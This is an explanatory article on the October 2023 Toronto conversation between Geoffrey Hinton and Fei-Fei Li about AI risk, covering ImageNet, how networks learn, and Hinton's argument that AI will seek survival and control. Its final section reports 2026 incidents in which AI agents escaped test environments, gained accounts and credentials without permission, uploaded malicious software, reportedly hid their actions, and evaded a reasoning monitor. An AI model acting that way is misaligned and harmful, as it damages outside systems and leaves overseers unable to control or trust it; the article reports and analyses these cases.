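# The October 2023 Toronto conversation between Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li on AI risk

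## The event and the two speakers

On the afternoon of 4 October 2023, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li discussed artificial intelligence (AI) and its risks on stage in Toronto. They had known each other since Li was a graduate student, but had never had such a conversation in public. Hinton, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called computing's Nobel Prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. He had spent much of 2023 warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Li, a professor at Stanford University and co-director of its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), created ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that Hinton's students used in 2012 to show how well neural networks could work. Hinton and Li agreed on much, including the dangers to jobs, elections and peace. They disagreed about extinction, which Hinton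 feared most and Li thought less pressing.

### A class for founders

The talk took place at the MaRS Discovery District, an innovation complex in downtown Toronto. Radical Ventures, a local venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, organised it, and the University of Toronto hosted. Jordan Jacobs, Radical's co-founder and managing partner, moderated. During the question period, someone on stage, probably Jacobs, said there were about 300 people in the room and 6,000 online, which fits the "hundreds" and "thousands" that Radical Ventures reported afterwards.

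University of Toronto's *Radical Ventures* (2023), a notice for a departmental watch party, gives a different date, 27 September. But Stanford HAI's *Simulcast* (2023), the page for a screening in California, gives Wednesday 4 October, as does a university notice from two days before the talk. The Canadian Press also published its report on 4 October, and CP24's copy, *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says the world is heeding warnings* (2023), has Hinton speaking "on Wednesday". The September date was probably an earlier plan.

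The fullest written record is an automatic transcript, Coconote's *Insights from Radical AI Founders Event*. It doesn't name the speakers, so readers have to identify them from context, which is easy when one addresses the other but hard in quick exchanges. It also garbles some words. For example, it has Li's family arriving from China in "Persepolis, New Jersey". Readers can check Hinton's central remarks on AI and control against the Canadian Press report, which quotes several of the same sentences almost word for word.

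Jacobs first asked the speakers about the 2012 contest, how each of them came to AI, and the ten years in which large technology companies built on their work while most other people paid little attention. They then discussed ChatGPT, Hinton's reasons for alarm, Li's reply, and what governments should do. The audience asked about children who rely on AI too much, how to test new models, what a university researcher can do without a company's computers, and how a start-up can build responsibly.

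The talk opened the Radical AI Founders Masterclass, a four-week programme that teaches AI researchers how to build companies. Stanford had billed it as two pioneers sharing their experience of start-ups. When Jacobs thanked the speakers at the end, he called Li a partner of the host, Radical Ventures, and Hinton an investor, but Li had invested too. BetaKit's *Radical Ventures raising new $550 million USD fund* names both among the fund's backers, and Li mentions her stakes in the fund and in some of the firm's companies in *Why I Joined Radical Ventures*. She had become the firm's scientific partner in February 2023 while staying full time at Stanford. Radical later co-led the first funding of her own company, World Labs, as Tong and Paul reported for Reuters in *‘AI godmother’ Fei-Fei Li raises $230 million to launch AI startup*.

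These interests don't explain the dispute over extinction, since Hinton and Li had both invested in the same firm and still disagreed. They are more relevant to the mood of the event. Jacobs, whose business is funding young researchers, ended the main discussion by urging them to pick the most ambitious problem they could find and use AI to solve it.

### How a neural network learns

Much of the conversation assumes some knowledge of how neural networks work. A neural network turns input numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph, into a guess, such as 70% leopard and 20% jaguar. It passes the numbers through layers of small units that multiply and add them. The multipliers, called weights or parameters, store what the network has learned. They start out random, so the network's first guesses are worthless.

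Training improves them by repetition. The computer runs a photograph through the network, compares the guess with the correct label, and measures the error. Then it works out, for every weight, whether a slight nudge up or down would shrink that error, and by how much. The list of all those nudges is the gradient. The computer applies a small fraction of each one and moves on to more pictures:

new weight = old weight + (small step × that weight's entry in the gradient)

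(Textbooks usually define the gradient with the opposite sign, as the direction in which the error grows, and subtract it, which gives the same result.) After training on enough pictures, the network can label new photographs.

The hard part is working out how to adjust weights many layers deep. The standard method is backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works backwards, layer by layer. The historian Hsu (2025) recounts in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams rediscovered the method and showed in two 1986 papers that it let networks learn several layers of features.

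A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. One example is GPT-4, the strongest model behind ChatGPT at the time of the talk. Nobody has to label the training text, because the right answer is the word that comes next. Large language models belong to a broader category called foundation models, which are very large models trained on broad data that can be used for many tasks. Li, whose Stanford colleagues coined the term, explained it on stage using the example of translation. Researchers used to train separate systems to translate and to summarise, whereas a model like GPT can do both and hold a conversation. Li added that some people reserve the term for models that use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Someone, apparently Hinton, replied that size and a huge amount of data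 are enough.

### ImageNet and the 2012 contest

In 2007 very few people thought AI needed more data. Li was then in her first year as an assistant professor at Princeton, and she had come to believe that her field was making little progress, with researchers designing ever more intricate models and training them on too few examples. She wanted a data set larger than anyone had seen. A respected mentor kindly advised her to drop the idea if she wanted tenure. Potential collaborators and funders stayed away.

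She and her students built it anyway, collecting pictures from the internet and paying gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label them. ImageNet came to about 15 million images in 22,000 categories. Hinton said his group in Toronto was making a data set of 60,000 images in ten categories in the same period, at five cents an image, and found even that a lot of work.

Li published ImageNet in 2009 and, by her own account, no one paid attention. So in 2010 she turned it into an annual contest. The full collection was too big for most people's hard drives, and the contest used a smaller version. ImageNet (2012), the official page for the third year, lists 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could offer five labels for each test picture, and it made an error if the correct label was not among them.

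Hinton's student Ilya Sutskever was sure that a neural network could win. He had some trouble persuading another student, Alex Krizhevsky, who had the skill to make it run fast, and in the end he shrank and prepared all the images himself, in exactly the form Krizhevsky needed. Krizhevsky then spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network, which now bears the name AlexNet, on a computer with two graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. Hinton meanwhile worried that computer vision researchers would take a win as proof that ImageNet was a poor test. He telephoned one of the most prominent, Jitendra Malik, and secured his agreement in advance that success on ImageNet would count. (Malik, he conceded, remembers ImageNet as his own suggestion.)

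AlexNet won with an error rate of 15.3%. Jacobs compared this on stage with 26% "the year before", but the official results, ImageNet (2012), list 26.2% as the runner-up's error in the same contest. They also show that the Toronto team's best entry used extra training pictures from the larger ImageNet collection. With only the pictures supplied to everyone, the team's error was 16.4%. Either way, the team won by about ten percentage points over methods that, as Hinton pointed out, very good researchers had been tuning for years.

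Li had a baby at home and had not planned to attend the workshop in Florence where she would announce the winner, but she bought a ticket when she saw the result. Hinton stayed in Toronto. The workshop room was small and packed, and some attendees attacked ImageNet as a bad data set. Hinton recalled that within about a year the fiercest critics of neural networks in computer vision were using them, some better than his own group did. He found it comforting that they had behaved as scientists should. Hsu says neural networks went from appearing in almost none of the leading vision papers before AlexNet to almost all of them afterwards.

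Each speaker had supplied something the other's work needed. Hinton's methods dated from the 1980s but had not consistently beaten their rivals, and Li's data had been public for three years without producing much. Progress also required fast graphics chips, which neither of them had developed. Google soon bought the company that Hinton and his two students had formed.

### Li at Google and Stanford

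Li said in Toronto that the ten years between AlexNet and ChatGPT, which most people see as a story about technology, were also the years in which "I grew from a scientist to a humanist". She credited this change to her time at Google. She worked there on sabbatical from January 2017 to September 2018, as a vice president and chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, the division that sells computing to other businesses. Bias and privacy problems were appearing, she said, then disinformation, and people in a small circle had begun to talk about jobs.

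In 2018 Li grew "personally anxious". The Cambridge Analytica scandal had just broken, revealing that a consultancy had obtained the personal information of about 87 million Facebook users and used it to target American voters. Li said the software was not exactly AI but showed what technology driven by algorithms could do to an election. She had to choose between Google and Stanford, and would return to Stanford only for an institute to study the human side of AI. *Fascination, persistence and optimism*, The Conversation's review of her memoir, mentions a controversy from those years that she left out of her account, over a proposed partnership between Google and the Pentagon.

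The CP24 report makes the change sound more sudden than it did on stage. In the report, Cambridge Analytica leads Li to realise that "we've got so many catastrophic risks". She said those words much later in the conversation, while summing up her views on weapons, disinformation, jobs and the weakness of the public sector in 2023.

The idea for the institute also goes back further than Li's Toronto account implies. In Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019), Li and John Etchemendy write that they first discussed it in Li's driveway in the summer of 2016, when Etchemendy was Stanford's provost and some months before Li joined Google. Li was concerned then that nearly all the people building AI came from mathematics, computer science and engineering, and that few were philosophers or historians and very few were women. By this account, Google made her more committed to an idea she already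 had. This version seems more reliable, since she wrote it much closer to the events and with someone who was there.

Li and Etchemendy announced the project in October 2018, a month after her sabbatical ended, and launched the institute in March 2019. They used "human-centred AI" to mean a programme for designing and governing the technology so that it supports people's abilities, dignity and control. The announcement, Stanford HAI's *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* (2018), calls for AI with more of the nuance of human thought, constant study of its effects on society, and tools that enhance people rather than replace them. It also states that, however uncertain AI's impact may be, "it remains well within our collective power to shape it", which anticipates her answer to Hinton five years later.

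### Autumn 2023

Hinton and Li spoke in Toronto ten months after OpenAI, the company Sutskever had co-founded, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The release let anyone with internet access try technology that a few laboratories had been watching for years. Hinton had left Google in May 2023 and had been warning the public about AI's risks since then. Li was active in Washington and had met President Biden in June to discuss AI.

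Their field was openly split over the danger of extinction. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, played it down. On the day of the talk, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Toronto language-model company Cohere, published a blog post calling existential fear of AI a distraction from protecting data, reducing bias and misinformation, and keeping people in charge of important decisions. Radical had invested in Cohere, Jacobs sat on its board, and Hinton was also a backer, according to the University of Toronto's *Jordan Jacobs on AI’s ‘profound’ implications, responsible development*.

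Governments had started to act, mostly by asking companies for voluntary commitments. A week earlier, Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, had presented a voluntary code under which companies promised to screen their data for bias and assess their systems for harm. Cohere signed it, but Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, refused, saying that Canada needed more builders and no more referees. Britain was preparing to host ministers, company heads and researchers at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November for the AI Safety Summit, the first international summit on the subject.

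## Why Hinton changed his mind about digital intelligence

For many years Hinton thought that machines cleverer than people were a long way off, and he was happy to leave the subject to philosophers and academics. He said so in Toronto just after Li had taken his former position, calling extinction an interesting question for universities and think tanks.

Hinton's more important change of mind was about the brain as a model for AI. He went into the field to find out how the brain works, and for fifty years he assumed that making an artificial network more like a brain would make it work better. This implied that machines still had a long way to go. In early 2023 he dropped the assumption and began to think that digital networks might already be the better design.

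### Jokes and analogue chips

PaLM, a large language model that Google announced in April 2022, impressed Hinton because it could explain why a lot of jokes were funny. He had long used this as a private test of whether a machine really "got it". ChatGPT did not change his mind, because he had already seen systems inside Google that were just as good.

Hinton explained that models were still terrible at telling jokes because they write one word at a time. A model can start a joke about a priest and a badger going into a bar without having worked out a punchline, so the one it eventually produces is feeble. Explaining a joke is easier because the model has the whole joke in front of it before it starts. "But we'll fix that," he added, referring to the trouble with telling jokes.

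Hinton's fear came from a hardware project that he didn't mention in Toronto. The fullest account is in Brindle's *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview that Radical Ventures published in the first week of May 2023. Digital chips use a lot of energy because every transistor has to behave exactly as specified. Hinton wanted to use analogue hardware instead, where a voltage represents the activity of each unit and a conductance (how easily current flows through a connection) represents each weight. The current through a connection is the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and currents that meet add up, so the circuit itself does the arithmetic. He hoped to run a large language model on 30 watts instead of megawatts, as he later told the journalist Nicholas Thompson in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024).

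No two analogue chips behave quite alike, and even a single chip drifts over time, so weights that work on one chip are no use on another. Each chip has to be trained separately, and what it has learned is lost when it fails, which is why Hinton called this "mortal computation". It also needs a learning method that works even when the chip's quirks are unknown. Hinton proposed one in late 2022, the forward-forward algorithm, but when he scaled it up it did not work nearly as well as backpropagation.

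Like an analogue chip, a brain uses little energy, differs from every other, and is mortal. Hinton's attempt to copy the brain was failing just as PaLM and GPT-4 were succeeding without copying it. He compared the experience to surrounding your opponent in Go and suddenly finding that she has surrounded you. Digital chips use a lot of energy because they are exact, but that exactness also allows thousands of copies of one network to learn together. At MIT CBMM's *CBMM10 Panel* that autumn, he said that digital intelligence was probably a better form of intelligence, but that people had to build it because it uses so much energy that it could never have evolved.

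### How the copies pool what they learn

On stage in Toronto, Hinton immediately discussed copies of digital models. When Li said it sounded as if this had made him so negative, he replied, "That's the moment I thought we're history."

The method takes the ordinary training of a neural network and spreads it over many machines. Engineers load the same network, with the same weights, onto each machine and give each one different text. Every copy computes a gradient, its list of small changes to the weights, from its own text. The machines then exchange their gradients and average them, one weight at a time:

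shared change = (change from copy 1 + change from copy 2 + … + change from copy N) ÷ N

Suppose there are three copies of a model, and for one particular weight, training on their separate texts gives changes of +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3. The average is +0.1, and all three copies move that weight by the same small fraction of 0.1. Each copy's weights now reflect all the text, although it has read only its own share. Because the copies started out identical and made the same changes, they are still identical and can repeat the process with the next batch of text.

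Hinton asked the audience to imagine 10,000 people who go off and read 10,000 different books. After each has read one, all of them know what is in all the books. "We could get to be very smart that way," he said. (Education, by comparison, he called hopeless and hardly worth paying for, then made an exception for the University of Toronto.)

People share knowledge more slowly, through language. A listener who trusts a speaker adjusts their own brain so that they might have said the same sentence. Hinton likened this to distillation, in which engineers train one network to imitate the outputs of another. They need this method when two networks have different designs, because a weight in one has no counterpart in the other. Networks still share knowledge somewhat better this way than people do. If a network labels a photograph 70% leopard and 20% jaguar, its imitator also gets a hint about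 how alike the two animals look, which the word "leopard" alone does not provide.

### Fifty billion to one

Hinton put figures on the difference. A model with a trillion weights shares a trillion numbers at a time, whereas a sentence carries a few hundred bits, a bit being a single 0 or 1. Assume that each number takes up 16 bits, which is a common format, and that a sentence holds 300:

1 trillion × 16 bits = 16 trillion bits

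16 trillion ÷ 300 ≈ 53 billion

Hinton's estimates of this advantage have varied. In the abstract in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, digital copies are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". For a later talk, in which he replaced the books with a thousand students each taking a different course, the summary on the website Stellar Moments gives the figure as billions. The estimate depends on the size of the model and on what one counts.

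Counting the bits sent greatly exaggerates the advantage, because most of them are redundant. Suppose one copy reads a book of 100,000 words, which is about 5 million bits as plain text. The resulting gradient takes up 16 trillion bits, but it follows entirely from the book and the current weights, which all the other copies already have. So the gradient can't give them more information about the book than the book itself. It probably gives them much less, since each update is small and blends many texts together. Hinton describes everyone ending up knowing every book, but a single real update leaves only a faint trace of any of them.

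Copies of a model mainly save reading time. A person reading one book a day would need 27 years to finish 10,000 books, but 10,000 copies can read them all in the time one copy needs for one book. That advantage is large enough to support Hinton's claim that the big chatbots have seen thousands of times more data than any person could. His favourite example comes from medicine. Brown reported from a May 2023 conference, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, that Hinton thinks a doctor who had seen 100 million patients would notice trends that a doctor who had seen a thousand would miss. Doctors do pool their experience through journals and training, but no single doctor has all of it in mind when a patient arrives with strange symptoms.

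Hinton's shorter versions of the argument also leave out some conditions. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," he said at the same conference, and University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li draw thousands to talk about responsible AI* likewise describes systems that share what they learn "instantly". This is roughly right for identical copies during training but wrong for a finished chatbot. Its weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so what one user tells it doesn't reach the copy talking to someone else. The philosopher Jennifer Nagel made a similar point at a Toronto conference in October 2025, where Hinton and Li again shared a stage. According to University of Toronto's *How should we live with AI?*, she said that developers update a model's parameters every six months or so, and that it doesn't learn during a conversation as people do.

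Hinton has run into this limit himself. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), he describes asking GPT-5 whether Geoffrey Hinton had won the Nobel Prize. It answered that he had not. When he objected, it replied that he must be thinking of the Turing Award, and it corrected itself only after searching the web. Hinton had won the physics prize in October 2024, probably too late for the model's training data to include much about it.

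Learning faster than people is also different from wanting power over them, and Hinton treats the two separately in his writing. His abstract for a Cambridge lecture in May 2023, *Two Paths to Intelligence* (Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2023), ends with the thought that digital computation "may soon be much more intelligent than us" and doesn't mention control. The version he wrote for a talk that November, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023), is almost the same but has a new ending. He suggests there that machines that are immortal and did not evolve should be less prone to religion and war than people are, but that people probably couldn't stop a superintelligence that wanted control. He concludes that the most urgent research question is how to ensure that it never wants control. Pooled learning helps to explain why people would lose a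 contest for control, but Hinton needs his separate argument about sub-goals to explain why there would be a contest.

### How much data a network needs

Besides the ability to pool data, Hinton argued in Toronto, digital networks that already have plenty of experience can learn a new task from only a few examples, which researchers call few-shot learning. Cognitive scientists used to point out that a network had to see thousands of cats before it could recognise one. Hinton said this was unfair because it compared an MIT undergraduate with a network that starts with random weights. A fair test would give the student and an already trained foundation model the same unfamiliar task, and by his account the model then compares quite favourably with people.

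Hinton was more careful at MIT, where he said only that the gap had become much smaller. He explained in statistical terms that a learner with a rich prior, meaning well-founded expectations about how things tend to go, needs less new evidence, and he saw no reason why a digital network couldn't have one. Li, whose doctorate was on learning from a single example, said that other statistical methods also allow pre-training, but that it produces a system that can handle many tasks only in neural networks.

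This is a good answer on how quickly a trained model learns something new, but it doesn't make networks data-efficient overall, because the model has already trained on far more text than the student will ever read. One could reply that evolution trained the student's brain for hundreds of millions of years, which makes the two hard to compare. More recently, Hinton has argued that models may not need much more data anyway. In June 2026 remarks reported by Fortune (2026), he described a model that reasons from its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another of its beliefs. The contradiction shows that something needs correcting, and the model can learn from it without any new text. If that works on a large scale, the pooling that alarmed him in 2023 will become a smaller part of his case.

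### Whether the machines understand

Jacobs ended the main discussion by asking whether these machines now have understanding and intelligence. The Coconote transcript records a "Yes" and then a "No" without naming the speakers. Jacobs later confirmed that the yes was Hinton's. The no was presumably Li's, since Jacobs was questioning only the two of them, but she never defended it. When the subject came up again, she talked about how to test models, especially the need for benchmarks on matters that affect society as well as on raw ability.

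A student asked Hinton what he would say to a future GPT to find out, in five minutes, whether it was a real advance. Hinton chose to answer a different question, whether GPT-4 understands, and defended his view that it does with an example. He had asked for test questions from Hector Levesque, a former Toronto colleague whose beliefs about AI are almost the opposite of his own. One question described a house whose rooms are white, yellow or blue, and asked what the owner should do to make them all white. Hinton thought that too easy, so he added that yellow paint fades to white within a year and that the rooms had to be white in two years' time. GPT-4's answer was to paint the blue rooms and not worry about the yellow ones.

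The other puzzle was how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers, each of whom has two sisters. The answer is one, because the brothers all have the same two sisters, Sally and one other girl. When Hinton tried the puzzle on an interviewer in Las Vegas, the interviewer multiplied and said six. Most chatbots of the time also got it wrong, but GPT-4 got it right, and Hinton did not see how it could do that without some reasoning.

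Hinton also argued more generally that a system can predict the next word quite well without understanding, but has to understand what came before to predict it really well. He expanded on this to Zhao in 2025. Old autocomplete programs kept a table of phrases and offered "chips" after "fish and" because that sequence was common. A modern network turns each word into a long list of numbers that represent features of its meaning, and learns how those features affect one another. Hinton believes people understand sentences in much the same way.

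The main objection to the puzzles is that a correct answer doesn't show how the system reached it. The internet is full of riddles about siblings, and a network trained on them might produce the right number by following a familiar pattern. Hinton had changed Levesque's question himself, so the model can't simply have remembered that one. But he also admitted that the model was very sensitive to wording. Someone who wrote "change" instead of "fade" complained to him that the puzzle hadn't worked. Hinton explained that faded paint stays faded, whereas paint that changes colour might change back. That may be the reason, but few people would worry about their walls changing back to yellow.

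Better evidence would come from testing many reworded versions of the same puzzle, or from looking inside the network. Hinton briefly mentioned an example of looking inside. Researchers had trained a network only on written moves from the board game Othello and found that it had built an internal model of the board. This is more persuasive than the puzzle about Sally's sisters because it shows how the network works as well as what it outputs, although a board game is much simpler than the real world. Current models solve both of Hinton's puzzles easily, but that doesn't settle the dispute, which was about what a right answer proves.

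Eryk Salvaggio, a media artist who spoke at the 2025 Toronto conference, thinks Hinton mistakes fluent language for thought. In Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton*, he imagines a bicycle with automatic gears and a language model attached. The gears fail on a hill, the rider presses a button to reset them, and a message appears: sorry, I thought I was on flat terrain. Salvaggio argues that the message describes what happened but gives no reason to think the bicycle experienced anything.

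This argument is strongest against a bolder claim Hinton has made since Toronto, when he told Thompson in 2024 that AI systems already have subjective experience. University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* reports that he took a similar position in June 2025, and that his former protégé Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, disagreed. The argument is weaker against the claim that AI systems understand in the practical sense of being able to work things out. Hinton's warning depends only on that practical understanding, because a machine that can outthink people is dangerous whether or not it feels anything.

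In an interview published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in October 2026, *AMD李飞飞首次发声*, Li said she had seen no clear evidence that a machine learning model has the kind of awareness people have. She called today's models pattern matchers whose behaviour has a mathematical explanation, and she connected awareness with having a body. One can doubt that a machine is aware and still think that it understands, so we can't quite tell from this interview whether she would still say that machines don't understand.

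Li's recent research, on machines that understand three-dimensional space and act in it, suggests where she thinks language models fall short. Pietro Perona, one of her doctoral supervisors, argued at the MIT panel that a machine can learn correlations from stored data but has to carry out experiments to learn about causes. Hinton told Zhao that he partly agrees, and that giving a model sight and a robot arm would teach it about the world much more efficiently. But he thinks a model could in principle learn about the world from enough text, and he has been surprised by how capable models have become through language alone.

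### Leaving Google

When Jacobs said in Toronto that Hinton had left Google largely to speak freely, Hinton corrected him. "That's the media story and it sounds good," he said. He said he had left because he was "old and tired and wanted to retire and watch Netflix", and he happened to have a chance to say some things about responsibility without worrying how Google would respond.

The media story goes back to a May 2023 New York Times headline, "The Godfather of A.I. Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead," which Fortune (2026) quotes in an excerpt from Robert Wright's book *The God Test*. Radical Ventures, Jacobs's firm, repeated the story that week in the introduction to Brindle's interview. But Hinton mentioned his age from the start. Brown's report from the same month gives it as part of the reason he left, alongside his change of mind.

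His later accounts make the departure sound more deliberate than the Netflix version does. He told Thompson that he was 75 and would have retired then anyway. But he also said that in about March 2023 he talked to other people who were scared, they encouraged him to go public, and he then decided to leave so that he could. He told Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had timed it so that he could speak freely to the New York Times on 1 May. Most likely, he was going to retire around then anyway and chose the date because he wanted to give a warning.

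Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, told reporters she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade at the company, especially after the 2020 ouster of Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of large language models (Fortune, 2023). Hinton's chronology answers part of this criticism, because he could hardly have warned in 2020 about a danger he came to take seriously only in 2023. But Mitchell was talking about discrimination, hate speech and pornography made without women's consent, which were already harming people and could be recognized without a theory of digital intelligence.

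## The extinction argument and Li's reply

When Jacobs asked what he had been trying to achieve by speaking out, Hinton complained that people use "AI risk" for several quite different things. He briefly covered unemployment, fake news and "battle robots", then said he worried most that people might develop a better form of intelligence and that it might take control and wipe them out.

### From the airport to taking control

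Hinton made his case in a few sentences. Laid out as premises, it runs:

1. People will build AI much smarter than themselves, since digital systems can pool what they learn.
2. Anything able to pursue a goal will form sub-goals, which are things it does because they help with that goal.
3. More control helps with almost any goal, so such a system will seek more control.
4. If something much smarter than people seeks control, it will get it.

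Hinton concluded that researchers have to find a way to stop AI systems from ever wanting control, because once one does, it will be too late.

Hinton explained sub-goals with the example of a trip to Europe. Anyone who wants to go there has to get to the airport first, and they know this without being told. He argued that a machine would likewise work out for itself that "if you want to get anything done, get more power", according to the Coconote transcript. AI researchers call this idea instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different goals tend to want the same means. Hinton later said at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, that smart systems would quickly develop two sub-goals, staying alive and getting more control, according to Fortune (2025). Survival is a sub-goal because a system can't finish its task if someone switches it off. The argument doesn't assume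 that the machine is malicious or conscious.

But the airport example also shows a gap in Hinton's argument. Owning the airport would make a traveller's trip easier, but she buys a ticket because taking over the airport would be far more trouble than it saved. Control is useful for almost anything, but it is worth seeking only when it is easy enough to get. So Hinton went too far when he said that anything able to form sub-goals will try to get more control. His claim is more plausible for a superintelligence, which might find control easy to get, and for open-ended tasks, which no limited step like buying a ticket can complete.

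The four premises also do not establish extinction, since a machine could take control and leave people alive. Hinton saw some hope in this, because machines that are immortal and did not evolve need not be "nasty competitive things". He agreed that this made them rather like the Greek gods, who keep people around for fun. Elon Musk had told him that AI would keep people because they make the world more interesting, which Hinton called a very thin thread to hang one's future from. He said that it was a time of huge uncertainty, that there were a lot of hypotheses in the argument, and that "you shouldn't take anything I say too seriously."

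Three years later, in an interview with The Atlantic, Hinton gave an example of how control might lead to extinction (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). Someone asks an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent concludes that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one realises that people wanted less carbon dioxide to make the world better for them to live in, and that getting rid of them is probably not what they meant.

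The example is odd because the smarter machine in it is the safer one. Today's chatbots can already infer that nobody who asks about carbon dioxide wants people killed, so misunderstanding is probably not the main danger. Hinton then made a stronger point, that a machine can understand what people want without caring about it. He said the main concern of present systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", with people's well-being coming second at best.

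### Academics, policymakers and plutonium

When Li asked to comment, Hinton said, "Nothing I said was controversial." She put extinction in one category and everything else on his list in another, which she labelled catastrophic. She then made several points about extinction, only some of which contradict his argument.

Li called the extinction argument, "with all due respect", a really interesting thought process for academia and think tanks to work on. Her reply was about who should do the work, and didn't deny any of the four premises. That view makes sense if superintelligence is far away, which is why Hinton, as he told her, used to hold it himself. So on this point they disagreed about timing.

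Li also felt responsible, as someone in the field, for ensuring that experts don't exaggerate, especially to policymakers. That is good advice whether the risk is large or small. Hinton had hedged his argument as a whole, but he stated some of its steps flatly, such as "We won't be able to stop them". A legislator who heard only that sentence would be more certain than Hinton claimed to be.

Her objection that machines don't act alone is more substantial. "Humans are in this messy process," she said, and they will put up guardrails and work together, which gives them "more than a fighting chance". This contradicts Hinton's premise that a much smarter system would get control if it wanted it. His answer came in a 60 Minutes interview the same month, where he said AI systems will be able to manipulate people because they will have learned from every novel ever written and from all the books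 by Machiavelli (quoted in Fortune, 2024). If he is right, having people in the process could be a weakness, since a machine that can't open a door itself may be able to talk someone into opening it. But Hinton has not shown that a machine could manipulate every institution that might notice, which is much harder than manipulating one person.

Finally, Li compared AI with nuclear weapons, while granting that nuclear technology is much narrower. She argued that building a bomb takes more than the theory of fission, because someone also has to obtain uranium or plutonium, engineer a whole system and bring together the talent. She was questioning how soon, or how easily, people could build a dangerous superintelligence. The comparison works quite well for training, which needs scarce chips, a lot of electricity and skilled staff, all of which governments can watch. It works less well once a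 model is trained, because anyone who obtains the weights can copy them at almost no cost, whereas every new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium. The history isn't very reassuring either, since physicists went from discovering fission to testing a bomb in under seven years.

Hinton's own forecasts have moved in the same direction. He used to expect AI to match or surpass people in 30 to 50 years, but by August 2025 he thought five to 20 years was a reasonable bet, according to Egan's CNN report *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. In 2026 he was one of 22 researchers behind a paper on what might happen if AI automates AI research. They warn that the resulting "intelligence explosion" could lead to a loss of control and, at the extreme, extinction, according to the Korean columnist 이 (2026) in *AI가 답했다 "인간을 없애라"*.

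Hinton and Li were closer in Toronto than their labels suggest. Li told Hinton she didn't disagree that people should be thinking about extinction. He later said he agreed with her completely, apparently meaning that the other risks were more urgent, and he singled out 2024, an election year in the United States. Neither gave a probability. They differed mainly over how soon the danger might arrive and whether it was a matter for governments or for academic discussion.

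Li kept to this ranking in a Guardian interview the next month. She said she respected the existential concern but was more worried about risks that are "here and now". Stanford HAI's *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li* uses those words as its headline for the interview.

### Agents that left their test environments

In 2023 Hinton used the example of a traveller to illustrate sub-goals, but by the summer of 2026 he could point to real cases. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). That month, hundreds of agents mounted a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. It found a fourth case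 in August.

Anthropic published a detailed assessment in September. All four cases began as security exercises in which a model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did because a contractor's environment was misconfigured. In the worst case, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public library that programmers install most Python packages from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

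The model pursued a chain of sub-goals. To upload the software it needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number, which required money. It tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency, and when that failed it found a free email service. Nobody had asked for any of these steps. They are good evidence for Hinton's second premise, and some evidence for his third, because the model kept acquiring access without permission.

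But the access was used only for the exercise. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. The investigators blamed recklessness, meaning a readiness to do harm to finish the task, and biased reasoning. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic more or less believed it. The company then reran the model from various points in the record with the evidence altered. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

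Other models behaved differently. An unreleased research model stopped its attack when it realised its target was real, but carried on in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When the investigators added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

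The Hugging Face case looks worse. Ma reports Hinton as saying that people told the agents to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and that the agents worked out how to collaborate and conspired to hide what they had done. Concealment is closer to what he fears, because a system that hides its actions from its overseers is harder to stop. But an agent might hide a forbidden shortcut just to get credit for the task, not to gain lasting power.

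The incidents give mixed support to Li's faith in human safeguards. People left the connection open and told the models that it was closed. One attack took place in January, and Anthropic didn't discover it until August. Its pre-release checks had given no warning of behaviour this severe. But people also found the incidents, published them and built new defences. Anthropic reports that its new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch such behaviour. A separate monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model kept presenting the attack as harmless in its reasoning. When Anthropic recreated that case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time, which is better but still high.

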